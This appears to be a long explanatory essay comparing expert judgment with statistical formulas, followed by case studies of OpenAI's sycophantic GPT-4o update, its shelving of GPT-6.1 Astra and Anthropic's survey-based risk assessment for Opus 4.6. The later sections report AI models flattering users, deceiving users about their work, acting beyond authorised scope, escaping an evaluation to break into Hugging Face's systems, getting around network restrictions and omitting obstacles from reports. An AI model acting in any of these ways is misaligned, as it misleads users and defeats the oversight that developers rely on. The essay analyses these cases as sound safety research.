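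*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a later comparison of expert judgment with a formula, this time for parole in Pennsylvania. The parole board made 743 decisions and followed its interviewer's recommendation in all but one. About a quarter of the released prisoners failed on parole within a year, for instance by committing a crime or absconding. The interviewers had rated each prisoner's risk, but none of their ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with failure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula based on the type of offense, past convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22.

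The formula was still a poor guide, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in outcomes. The study also couldn't show how the 15 percent of prisoners whom the board refused would have behaved, so the interviewers may have been good at spotting the most dangerous ones. Dawes and colleagues accept that one can explain away any single study in this way, but they reply that each study needs a different excuse and that nobody has produced data to support the excuses.

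### How often experts won

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behavior and found that formulas were, on average, about 10 percent more accurate than experts. Kahneman and Klein report that formulas did better in 63 of the review's 136 studies, experts did better in 8, and the other 65 found no real difference. Even when the two are about equally accurate, the formula can be the better choice because it usually costs much less than an expert's time.

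The advantage looks modest in other reviews too. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found statistical methods "somewhat" more accurate.

Meehl set two rules for comparing experts and formulas fairly. Both should have the same data, and researchers should test the formula on cases they didn't use to build it, because it may fit chance patterns in the original cases that won't recur. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, likewise limit their claim for formulas to predictions "based on the same evidence".

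In most of the few cases where experts did better, they had more information than the formula used. In one hospital study, an intensive-care doctor who had examined the patients predicted outcomes better than a standard severity score did. Dawes and colleagues suspect that the doctor noticed something at the bedside that the score omitted. A newer version of the score later predicted survival better than doctors did, so this kind of advantage may not last.

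### Why a simple formula does so well

Unlike a person, a formula always gives the same answer for the same file. Suppose an expert weighs the facts correctly on average, but the verdict also varies with mood and the previous case. Suppose also that a formula with the same weights has a correlation of 0.30 with the outcome. If the random variation adds as much variance to the expert's verdicts as the facts do, the expert's correlation is 0.30/√2, or about 0.21.

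In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He estimated how much weight each clinician gave to the test's 11 scales, then applied those weights to new cases as a formula. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that 26 of the 29 formulas did better than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula used only the clinician's own weights, so the improvement must have come from applying them consistently.

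The weights don't have to be very good. Dawes used test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college to predict how professors would later rate 111 psychology graduate students. On new cases, a formula with statistically fitted weights had a correlation of 0.38 with those ratings. When he put the three measures on a common scale and simply added them, the correlation was 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19, but he had comparable ratings for just 23 students, so that figure could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction.

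### People who overrule a formula

Few organizations leave a decision entirely to a formula. They usually give its recommendation to a person who can overrule it, hoping that person will do so only when the formula is wrong.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The firms adopted the test at different times across 131 locations, which let the researchers compare workers hired before and after its adoption. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer. The study covered 300,000 hires, according to ERE's trade-press report *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*.

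Managers could still hire people against the test's recommendation, but managers who made many exceptions ended up with worse workers than managers who had similar applicants and made few. If they had made those exceptions because they noticed something valuable, their workers should have been better. Some of the exceptions may still have been wise, since this compares managers, not individual hires. Hoffman and colleagues measured quality mainly by how long workers stayed, so a manager who hired someone for being kind to customers may have gotten what they wanted even if that person soon left.

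Bail judges are harder to evaluate, because nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed statistical methods to deal with this missing information and applied them to one American city, where judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

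The remaining 10 percent of judges improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. A rule against all overrides would prevent those improvements. A court could give these judges more freedom to override than their colleagues, but it would have to identify them from their records, since the other judges presumably believed in their overrides too.

#### The arithmetic of overruling

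Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no forecasts and is right 80 percent of the time. An expert who reverses 10 out of 100 forecasts at random will, on average, correct two mistakes and introduce eight, so accuracy falls to 74 percent. To improve accuracy, the expert must be right in more than half of the reversals, although only a fifth of all the formula's forecasts are wrong.

Meehl recognized that an expert can sometimes improve on a formula by overruling it. The encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* mentions his best-known illustration, the "broken leg" scenario. Suppose a formula based on a man's habits gives a 90 percent chance that he will go to the movies tonight, but a friend knows that he broke his leg this morning. The friend should ignore the formula. A broken leg is decisive, easy to verify, and so rare that a formula built from past outings would probably leave it out. An impression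 that the man is tired of movies has none of these advantages.

People seem to see exceptions to a rule much more often than they occur. In an experiment that Dawes and colleagues describe, participants chose which of two baseball players had won an annual award. They knew that the winner's team had finished higher 70 percent of the time. Always choosing the player whose team finished higher would have given them 14 correct answers. On average they got fewer, and those who knew more about baseball did worse than those who knew less, apparently because they followed this rule less often. Researchers have tried this kind of experiment in only a few settings.

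Combining a model's forecast with an expert's by a fixed formula may work better than letting the expert overrule the model. Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch studied business forecasts for which managers had information that the statistical models lacked. They recommended "50% model and 50% manager", which gives the manager's knowledge some weight in every case without letting the manager decide which cases are special.

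#### Following the formula for protection

People may follow a formula for reasons other than trust in its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, for example, a judge who followed the recommendation can cite it to defend the decision.

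Elections give some idea of how judges respond to scrutiny. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They soon returned to their usual behavior, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

Porter's theory predicts that officials who expect outside critics will stick to a rule. But a judge who wants votes might detain more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm, so the election result only partly supports the theory. The result suggests that pressure can make officials follow a number more closely without noticeably improving their decisions.

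### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein spent his studying how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree about intuition when they began working together, but agreed on most points. Both accepted that expert intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern the expert has learned, even if the expert can't say what it is.

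Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could tell that some babies were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how they knew. When researchers questioned them about particular babies, they identified a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which researchers turned into a training program.

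Kahneman and Klein conclude that an intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. A nurse can learn to recognize infection in babies because sick babies show signs of it and she finds out within days whether she was right. Stock picking fails the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a stock's future price, traders would already have bought or sold until the price reflected it.

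Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often predicted which patients on his ward would get typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between. Conversely, if a safety reviewer's every objection stops a product launch, the reviewer never learns which objections were wrong and may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

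An expert's confidence doesn't show whether the conditions for trusting their judgment hold. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict their performance. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt just as sure about the next candidate.

The psychologist James Shanteau reviewed which professions develop real expertise. Livestock judges, test pilots, astronomers and chess masters did well. Stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff did badly, which fits the later findings on bail and hiring. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Auditors, for example, may be skilled with hard data, such as the money customers owe, but much less so at noticing signs of fraud. So an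 expert with an excellent reputation may be weakest at the soft judgment an organization is thinking of trusting.

The two conditions also explain why formulas beat experts in so many contests. Most of the tasks were noisy and had only weak clues. People have trouble finding weak clues and even more trouble using them consistently. Where a clue is strong and feedback is quick, Kahneman and Klein expect experienced people to find it without a formula. The contests therefore provide little evidence about the judgment of a fire commander who orders a crew out of a building because the floor feels wrong.

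### What the pathologists saw

Experts may notice something important even when their overall judgment is useless. In 1972 Hillel Einhorn, who studied decision-making, published research on 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then fatal. Pathologists looked at slides of the patients' tissue, rated nine features they considered relevant, and gave each case an overall severity rating.

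The overall ratings had correlations close to zero with how long the patients had lived, and some ran in the wrong direction. But when Einhorn put the ratings of individual features into a statistical formula, it did predict survival, though only modestly. Dawes takes this as the clearest illustration that experts are better at knowing what to look for than at combining what they find.

The result doesn't fully support either side of the argument. The pathologists' overall ratings alone would have suggested that they had nothing to contribute, but the formula had no data except their other ratings, which were soft information. Dawes and colleagues recommend collecting such ratings deliberately. If clinicians think their overall feeling about a patient matters, they can record it as a rating, and researchers can test whether it improves the forecast.

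An organization could do the same by asking its reviewers what they noticed as well as what they concluded. It would need many cases, because Dawes puts the minimum for reliable fitted weights at 15 or 20 per measure, or 135 to 180 for nine features. The reviewers would also have to rate honestly. Einhorn's pathologists had no reason to distort their ratings, unlike the European loan officers who seem to have inflated their questionnaire answers to improve their chances of promotion.

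### When the number and the expert answer different questions

In all these comparisons, the researchers scored the expert and the formula against the same outcome, such as survival or a new conviction. A formula deserved trust because it had predicted that outcome in other cases. The figures in disputes about the McNamara fallacy often have no such record of prediction, and they may not measure what worries the expert.

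Mulloy's erosion margin for the Challenger launch didn't measure how quickly a cold O-ring would move, and Stafford's waiting times didn't measure the neglect that relatives complained about. Meehl's findings give no reason to favor the numbers in such disputes, because nobody had tested whether the numbers predicted what the expert or the relatives feared.

A figure can also be excellent for one purpose and irrelevant to another. Bishop and Trout describe a formula that accounts for 83 percent of the variation in auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines, which is better than expert tasters can do. An investor should use the formula, but someone who wants to know whether a bottle has spoiled should still ask a person to taste it.

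Kahneman and Klein say an organization can replace judgment with a formula only if it has the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases and enough at stake to justify the cost. Conditions must also be stable enough that the formula is likely to keep working. Consumer lending meets these requirements, and Kahneman and Klein approve of its switch to formulas. The first launch of a new kind of product usually fails at least two of them, because there are no similar cases and nobody can be sure which variables matter.

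Dawes would not necessarily give up on formulas when the goal is hard to measure. A graduate school, he notes, wants to know who will have a fulfilling career, which it can't measure for at least 20 years. He still thinks that adding up test scores, grades and letters of recommendation may be better than relying on a committee's overall impression. This is a serious challenge to the view that an unmeasurable goal is reason enough to trust experts. But the evidence that such sums work comes from cases where researchers could measure the outcome. A simple sum also ignores anything its designer left out, which is usually what experts object to.

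The table shows how the evidence applies to a dispute between a number and an expert.

| | Expert has had regular cases and prompt feedback | Expert has not |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has tested the number against the outcome in dispute | Use the formula, include the expert's observations, and allow exceptions for decisive facts it omits | Use the formula, as in parole decisions |
| Nobody has tested it | Give the expert more weight, as with a fire commander who fears a collapse | Neither has earned much trust, so look for evidence that bears on the worry itself |

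Many of the hardest decisions belong in the bottom right cell, where an untested number conflicts with the judgment of an expert who has never seen the feared failure. Boisjoly's case partly fits there. His inspections qualified him to compare the damage from earlier flights, but he had never seen a joint fail completely in flight, so he had less basis for predicting whether Challenger's would. NASA could have trusted his comparison of the damage without accepting his forecast.

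Klein's "premortem" is one way to collect such observations before an organization commits to a plan. Members of the project team imagine that the plan has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. The leader reads out one reason, then everyone else does the same in turn. People who would hesitate to predict failure may find it easier to explain an imaginary one, and each explanation gives the team something specific to check.

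## AI release decisions on GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that had scored well but that some of its own reviewers disliked. It withdrew the update within days. In September 2026 it decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of problems found in internal testing. The GPT-4o update is better documented, because OpenAI published an explanation a week later and reporters then interviewed many of its employees.

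### How OpenAI built and tested the update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes involving the model's memory and fresher data.

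Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy means flattering and agreeing with the user even when honest disagreement would be more useful. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user feedback gives the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If feedback has 30 percent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 7.1 to 6.2. Raising the weight to 40 percent leaves the frank answer ahead, by 6.8 to 6.6. Raising it again to 50 percent puts the flattering answer ahead, by 7 to 6.5, and training starts to reward flattery.

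Engineers made many candidate versions of the update, each with a slightly different recipe, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company first narrowed the candidates to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety in offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions without involving users.

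OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the remaining candidates to some users and comparing how they responded. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH also had to go through a "vibe check", in which experienced staff used the model and judged how it behaved. The Times reported that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran this check. A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language.

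No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, but mainly to track progress. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

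### Launch and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the HH update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential." By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it started a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

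OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and concluded that its testers had noticed a problem its metrics had missed. This nearly satisfies the outcome test, because the testers objected before the launch and the company agreed with them within days. The users who complained were OpenAI's most vocal, however, so their complaints don't establish that most people disliked HH, and users in the A/B test had liked it. But popularity was a poor test for this fault, because people can enjoy flattery and still be worse off for it.

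OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding by going back further. So even after HH had failed, OpenAI kept a model that Altman had criticized for its manner, partly because of its measured gains. Neither account mentions whether Model Behavior had objected to GG. If it hadn't, its judgment caught a sharp change in April but missed a milder one in March.

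Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of these people died. HH was the default model for only a few days, so its launch can't account for most of the harm they describe.

### The two accounts of the warning

OpenAI and the Times agree that the scores were good, that some reviewers were uneasy and that OpenAI gave the scores more weight. They differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and that some said the model felt slightly off. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

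Both accounts could be true. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its statement covers only what testers flagged during hands-on testing. A team might discuss a problem on Slack without entering it in a formal review. Or OpenAI may have used "explicitly flagged" narrowly to make its decision look more reasonable. The employees also had reasons to emphasize the warning, since by November HH's failure was widely known and OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits over ChatGPT.

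If a decision-maker hears only that a model feels slightly off, it isn't obvious what to check. For a complaint about sycophancy, OpenAI could have asked HH and GG to assess the same 100 bad business plans and counted how many each one praised, which would have taken much less time than building a full evaluation. NASA could have made a similar check with the Challenger flight record.

OpenAI's admission that it overrode its testers is more credible than the rest of its account. The admission is unflattering, so the company had no obvious reason to invent it, and the Times reported the same thing from its own sources. Neither account includes the original messages showing what the testers told the people who made the decision.

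### Return visits as a measure of success

Nick Turley, who became the head of ChatGPT in 2025, had worked at the consumer technology companies Dropbox and Instacart. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of the chatbot. Turley told the Times that this was controversial, because researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive it was and didn't see why usage should matter. By April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team.

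OpenAI has a reasonable case for measuring return visits. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that they show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them or because they have come to depend on it. OpenAI had some evidence of dependence from a month-long study, run with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, but the result was a reason not to treat more use as proof of benefit.

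The A/B test was also weak because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just used to train the update. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would therefore probably do well in the test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, even though no employee was gaming the metrics.

A good result could therefore have made sycophancy slightly more likely. Suppose that 10 percent of updates are too sycophantic, and that users favor 95 percent of those and 70 percent of the others. After a good A/B test, the probability that an update is too sycophantic is

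(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 0.095 / 0.725 = 13.1 percent.

If reviewers are uneasy about 70 percent of sycophantic updates and 15 percent of the others, whatever the A/B result, their unease raises the probability that this update is sycophantic to 41 percent. With these invented figures, the good A/B score does not offset the reviewers' concern.

Even a 41 percent chance that the model is sycophantic might not justify holding the update. Suppose that holding an update is equally bad whether or not the model is sycophantic. If releasing a sycophantic model is five times as bad as holding, as in the earlier release example, the threshold is again 20 percent and OpenAI should hold. If it is only twice as bad, because the company can reverse the launch in a day, the threshold is 50 percent and OpenAI should go ahead. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it may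 have thought a mistake would do little harm. Its later statement that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" suggests that it changed its mind about the harm as well as about the testers.

### Which explanations fit

OpenAI's account is consistent with the explanation that it favored evidence that was easier to compare. It described the choice as whether to withhold an update with positive results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The word "only" suggests that OpenAI gave the testers' evidence less weight because it was subjective. But the company could also have been weighing a few employees' taste against the preferences of the people it was building the product for. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what OpenAI would have done if the same testers had presented their concern as a score, which nobody tried.

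The deciders knew about the unease, but the warning may have lost its content before it reached them. If Model Behavior was discussing sycophancy and the deciders heard only that HH felt "slightly off", that loss is what one would expect when soft information passes between people. However, "slightly off" comes from a public statement that OpenAI wrote after the failure, and the deciders may have heard more. The accounts also don't give the number of management levels between the reviewers and the deciders, so the case can't test the effect of hierarchical distance.

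Fear of outside critics explains little about OpenAI's decision to release the update. The company hadn't planned to announce it prominently, and no court or legislature was waiting for a justification. Someone who held back a popular version might still have had to defend the delay to colleagues, but that pressure is weaker than the kind Porter described.

An explanation based on rewards fits the case better. HH improved the figure that the product team cared about, and the reviewers had no comparable figure. The pressure to increase use also continued after OpenAI had measured the possible harm. In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, which was less validating and which outside experts found safer. It then estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In October Turley nonetheless declared a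 "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The goals in an accompanying memo included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

The memo suggests that usage figures still strongly influenced OpenAI after the harm had been counted. The count should have weakened that influence if OpenAI had neglected the harm only because nobody had counted it. But GPT-5 and further safety changes in October show that OpenAI didn't ignore the harm, and Altman believed that the company had mitigated the serious problems. The Times also didn't report whether anyone's pay depended on return visits, so the evidence that rewards played a role is suggestive at best.

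Prendergast's model of yes-men fits poorly, at least for the Model Behavior team, which objected to a candidate even after seeing that it was popular and scored well.

### The promise to block launches

On 2 May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

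The commitment covers two different situations. In the first, a company has a rough measure of bad behavior and acts on it. In the second, it has no such measure, or the measure looks fine, and the only reason to hold the launch is that experienced people are uneasy. The GPT-4o launch was an example of the second. A company could build many new evaluations and act on all their results without ever having to act on unease alone.

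OpenAI's later documents mostly provide evidence of the first kind. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, OpenAI mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Alignment here means how well a model's behavior matches what people want from it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users. Bad behavior could stop a model even before employees used it, which is a real change from April 2025, although the block works through an evaluation.

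### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it wouldn't. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI made the decision because researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story published by NPR, also attributes the decision to concerns "voiced by its researchers".

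Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model performed poorly on alignment tests and had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, not always telling users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It would go ahead without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools or services when that might be unsafe.

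So measured regressions and researchers' concerns both contributed to the decision not to release the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for scope, authorization and communication with users. It isn't clear whether a researcher noticed something odd and then measured it, or whether a routine test found the problem first. Nothing in OpenAI's quoted statements suggests that researchers objected despite good alignment results, so the decision doesn't test the harder half of the 2025 promise.

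GPT-6.1 Astra also had a predecessor that was hard to improve on. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore match its predecessor's score on this test but not improve on it. Neither Rai nor Bloomberg gives GPT-6.1 Astra's result.

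Some news stories about the decision include findings on other models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes simulated attacks in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, but the institute was testing GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1 Astra. The article also describes an agent that got around OpenAI's network restrictions during training on 20 September. OpenAI says that agent wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra either.

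GPT-6.1 Astra's strengths and faults may have had a common source. Jain told reporters that OpenAI had to balance staying within scope against "avoiding laziness" when a task gets difficult (Anews, *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the new model had improved on laziness. A model that keeps going past obstacles will finish more tasks, but some obstacles are there because the user doesn't want it to go further. HH had a similar problem, since the warmth that users liked in the A/B test was hard to distinguish from the flattery that led to its withdrawal.

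### What OpenAI did next

Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while NPR called it a delay. Both are partly right. OpenAI gave up on that version but planned to train its base further and build new GPT-6 models from it, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). The company had other products to sell in the meantime. It had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, and on 26 October it published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI therefore gave up much less by holding back one version than it would have by abandoning the whole line.

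OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

The new model didn't improve on every point. OpenAI wrote in its system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that its new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

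OpenAI may have judged the new regression smaller, or thought that its stronger safeguards made up for it. Without comparable scores for all three models, an outsider can't tell what standard OpenAI applied or whether it had changed. The release suggests that a measured regression in behavior doesn't automatically stop a launch. Someone still has to judge how much honesty in reporting is enough, even when they start from a test score.

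### Comparing the two decisions

The two decisions don't establish that OpenAI ignored its experts in 2025, learned from the mistake and listened to them in 2026, because too much else had changed by then.

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness or popularity | Good offline scores, and users preferred it | Better at long tasks and writing |
| Tests of the behavior in dispute | None in the release process | Worse than its predecessor |
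| Staff concerns | Some reviewers thought it felt off | Researchers raised safety concerns |
| Outside scrutiny | Little before launch | Intense after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Decision | Release, then roll back | Don't release |

Staff were worried both times, but only the 2026 worries were accompanied by bad results on tests designed to detect the problem. If those results made the difference, OpenAI still gives measurable evidence more weight than unease, and it avoided a repeat of 2025 by measuring more things. This is a good remedy for many purposes, but it fails when nobody has thought to measure the next fault, as happened with sycophancy in OpenAI's 2025 release process.

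Outside pressure could instead explain why the two decisions differed. OpenAI announced its decision the day before both its developer conference and a meeting between AI executives and President Trump in Washington. Altman had endorsed a slower pace of development, and OpenAI had strengthened its alignment thresholds after the Hugging Face break-in. Releasing a model that was worse at staying within limits would have been hard to defend that month. The company faced little outside scrutiny before it released HH in 2025.

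The outcome test also can't be applied to both decisions in the same way. GPT-4o's fault became public because OpenAI released the model, so the case is subject to the same hindsight and selection biases as inquiries after any failure. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public, so nobody will learn how much harm it would have done. Holding it back may have been right given the risk, even if its release would have gone smoothly.

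A better test of the 2025 promise would be a model that passed its behavioral evaluations and pleased users but still made experienced testers uneasy. To prepare for that case, OpenAI could have reviewers record a verdict on every candidate before they see its A/B results, then compare those verdicts with what happens after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so at that rate it would take ten years to collect 50 outcomes. Reviewers could rate all the finalists for each update, but OpenAI would see how the public responded only to the version it released.

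## How AI companies judge risk once their tests stop discriminating

For the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic assessed whether the model could do AI research by itself, because a model that speeds up the development of its successors could bring dangerous abilities before people are prepared for them. Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of the automated tests for this that they were no longer useful, so Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

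The survey was about a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If Opus 4.6 had reached it, the company would have had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals its makers didn't intend and explain how it had reduced them.

A test can rule this ability out if the model fails, since a model that can't do a junior researcher's individual tasks can't replace one. A pass is much less informative, because the job involves more than the tasks on the test. Suppose 20 percent of models at this stage could replace a junior researcher, and the tests are so easy that 99 percent of those pass, along with 95 percent of the others. After a pass, the probability is

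(0.20 × 0.99) / (0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.198 / 0.958 = 20.7 percent,

which is hardly different from before.

Some of the real tests were more informative than that. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes at length from the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. In one test, the model had to make code for graphics chips run faster. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of an expert's work, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental setup. It also solved just under half of 45 hard programming problems, slightly below Anthropic's threshold. The company wrote that it was in a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult".

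### How Anthropic arrived at zero out of 16

Anthropic asked the 16 employees whether, within three months, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. It asked them to assume modest improvements to the model's scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

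Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't answered "unlikely". It had some reason to, because several had given other answers that were inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. According to the system card, all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic reported the result as zero out of 16.

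Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on the survey. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the survey for an outside review of the report. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

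The lowest answer available to employees was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40 percent, Anthropic would still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. For a safety decision, a 40 percent chance is very different from a 1 percent chance. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people give any percentage.

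Anthropic contacted only the employees whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. If two of the eleven who answered "unlikely" had also misread the question, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed anyone hard to change their answer, but pointed out that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey.

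One of the five never said that the chance was below 50 percent. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It would have been more accurate to say that 15 participants put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one didn't directly answer. METR dropped the objection from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

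The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level at stake, and opened it by telling employees that their answers were a main input to the decision. The heading above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems. If 17 percent of staff thought the model met the threshold, even a random sample of 16 would have had about a 5 percent chance of including none of them.

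METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any credible report, after months of use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. If AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously without anyone's job being fully automated.

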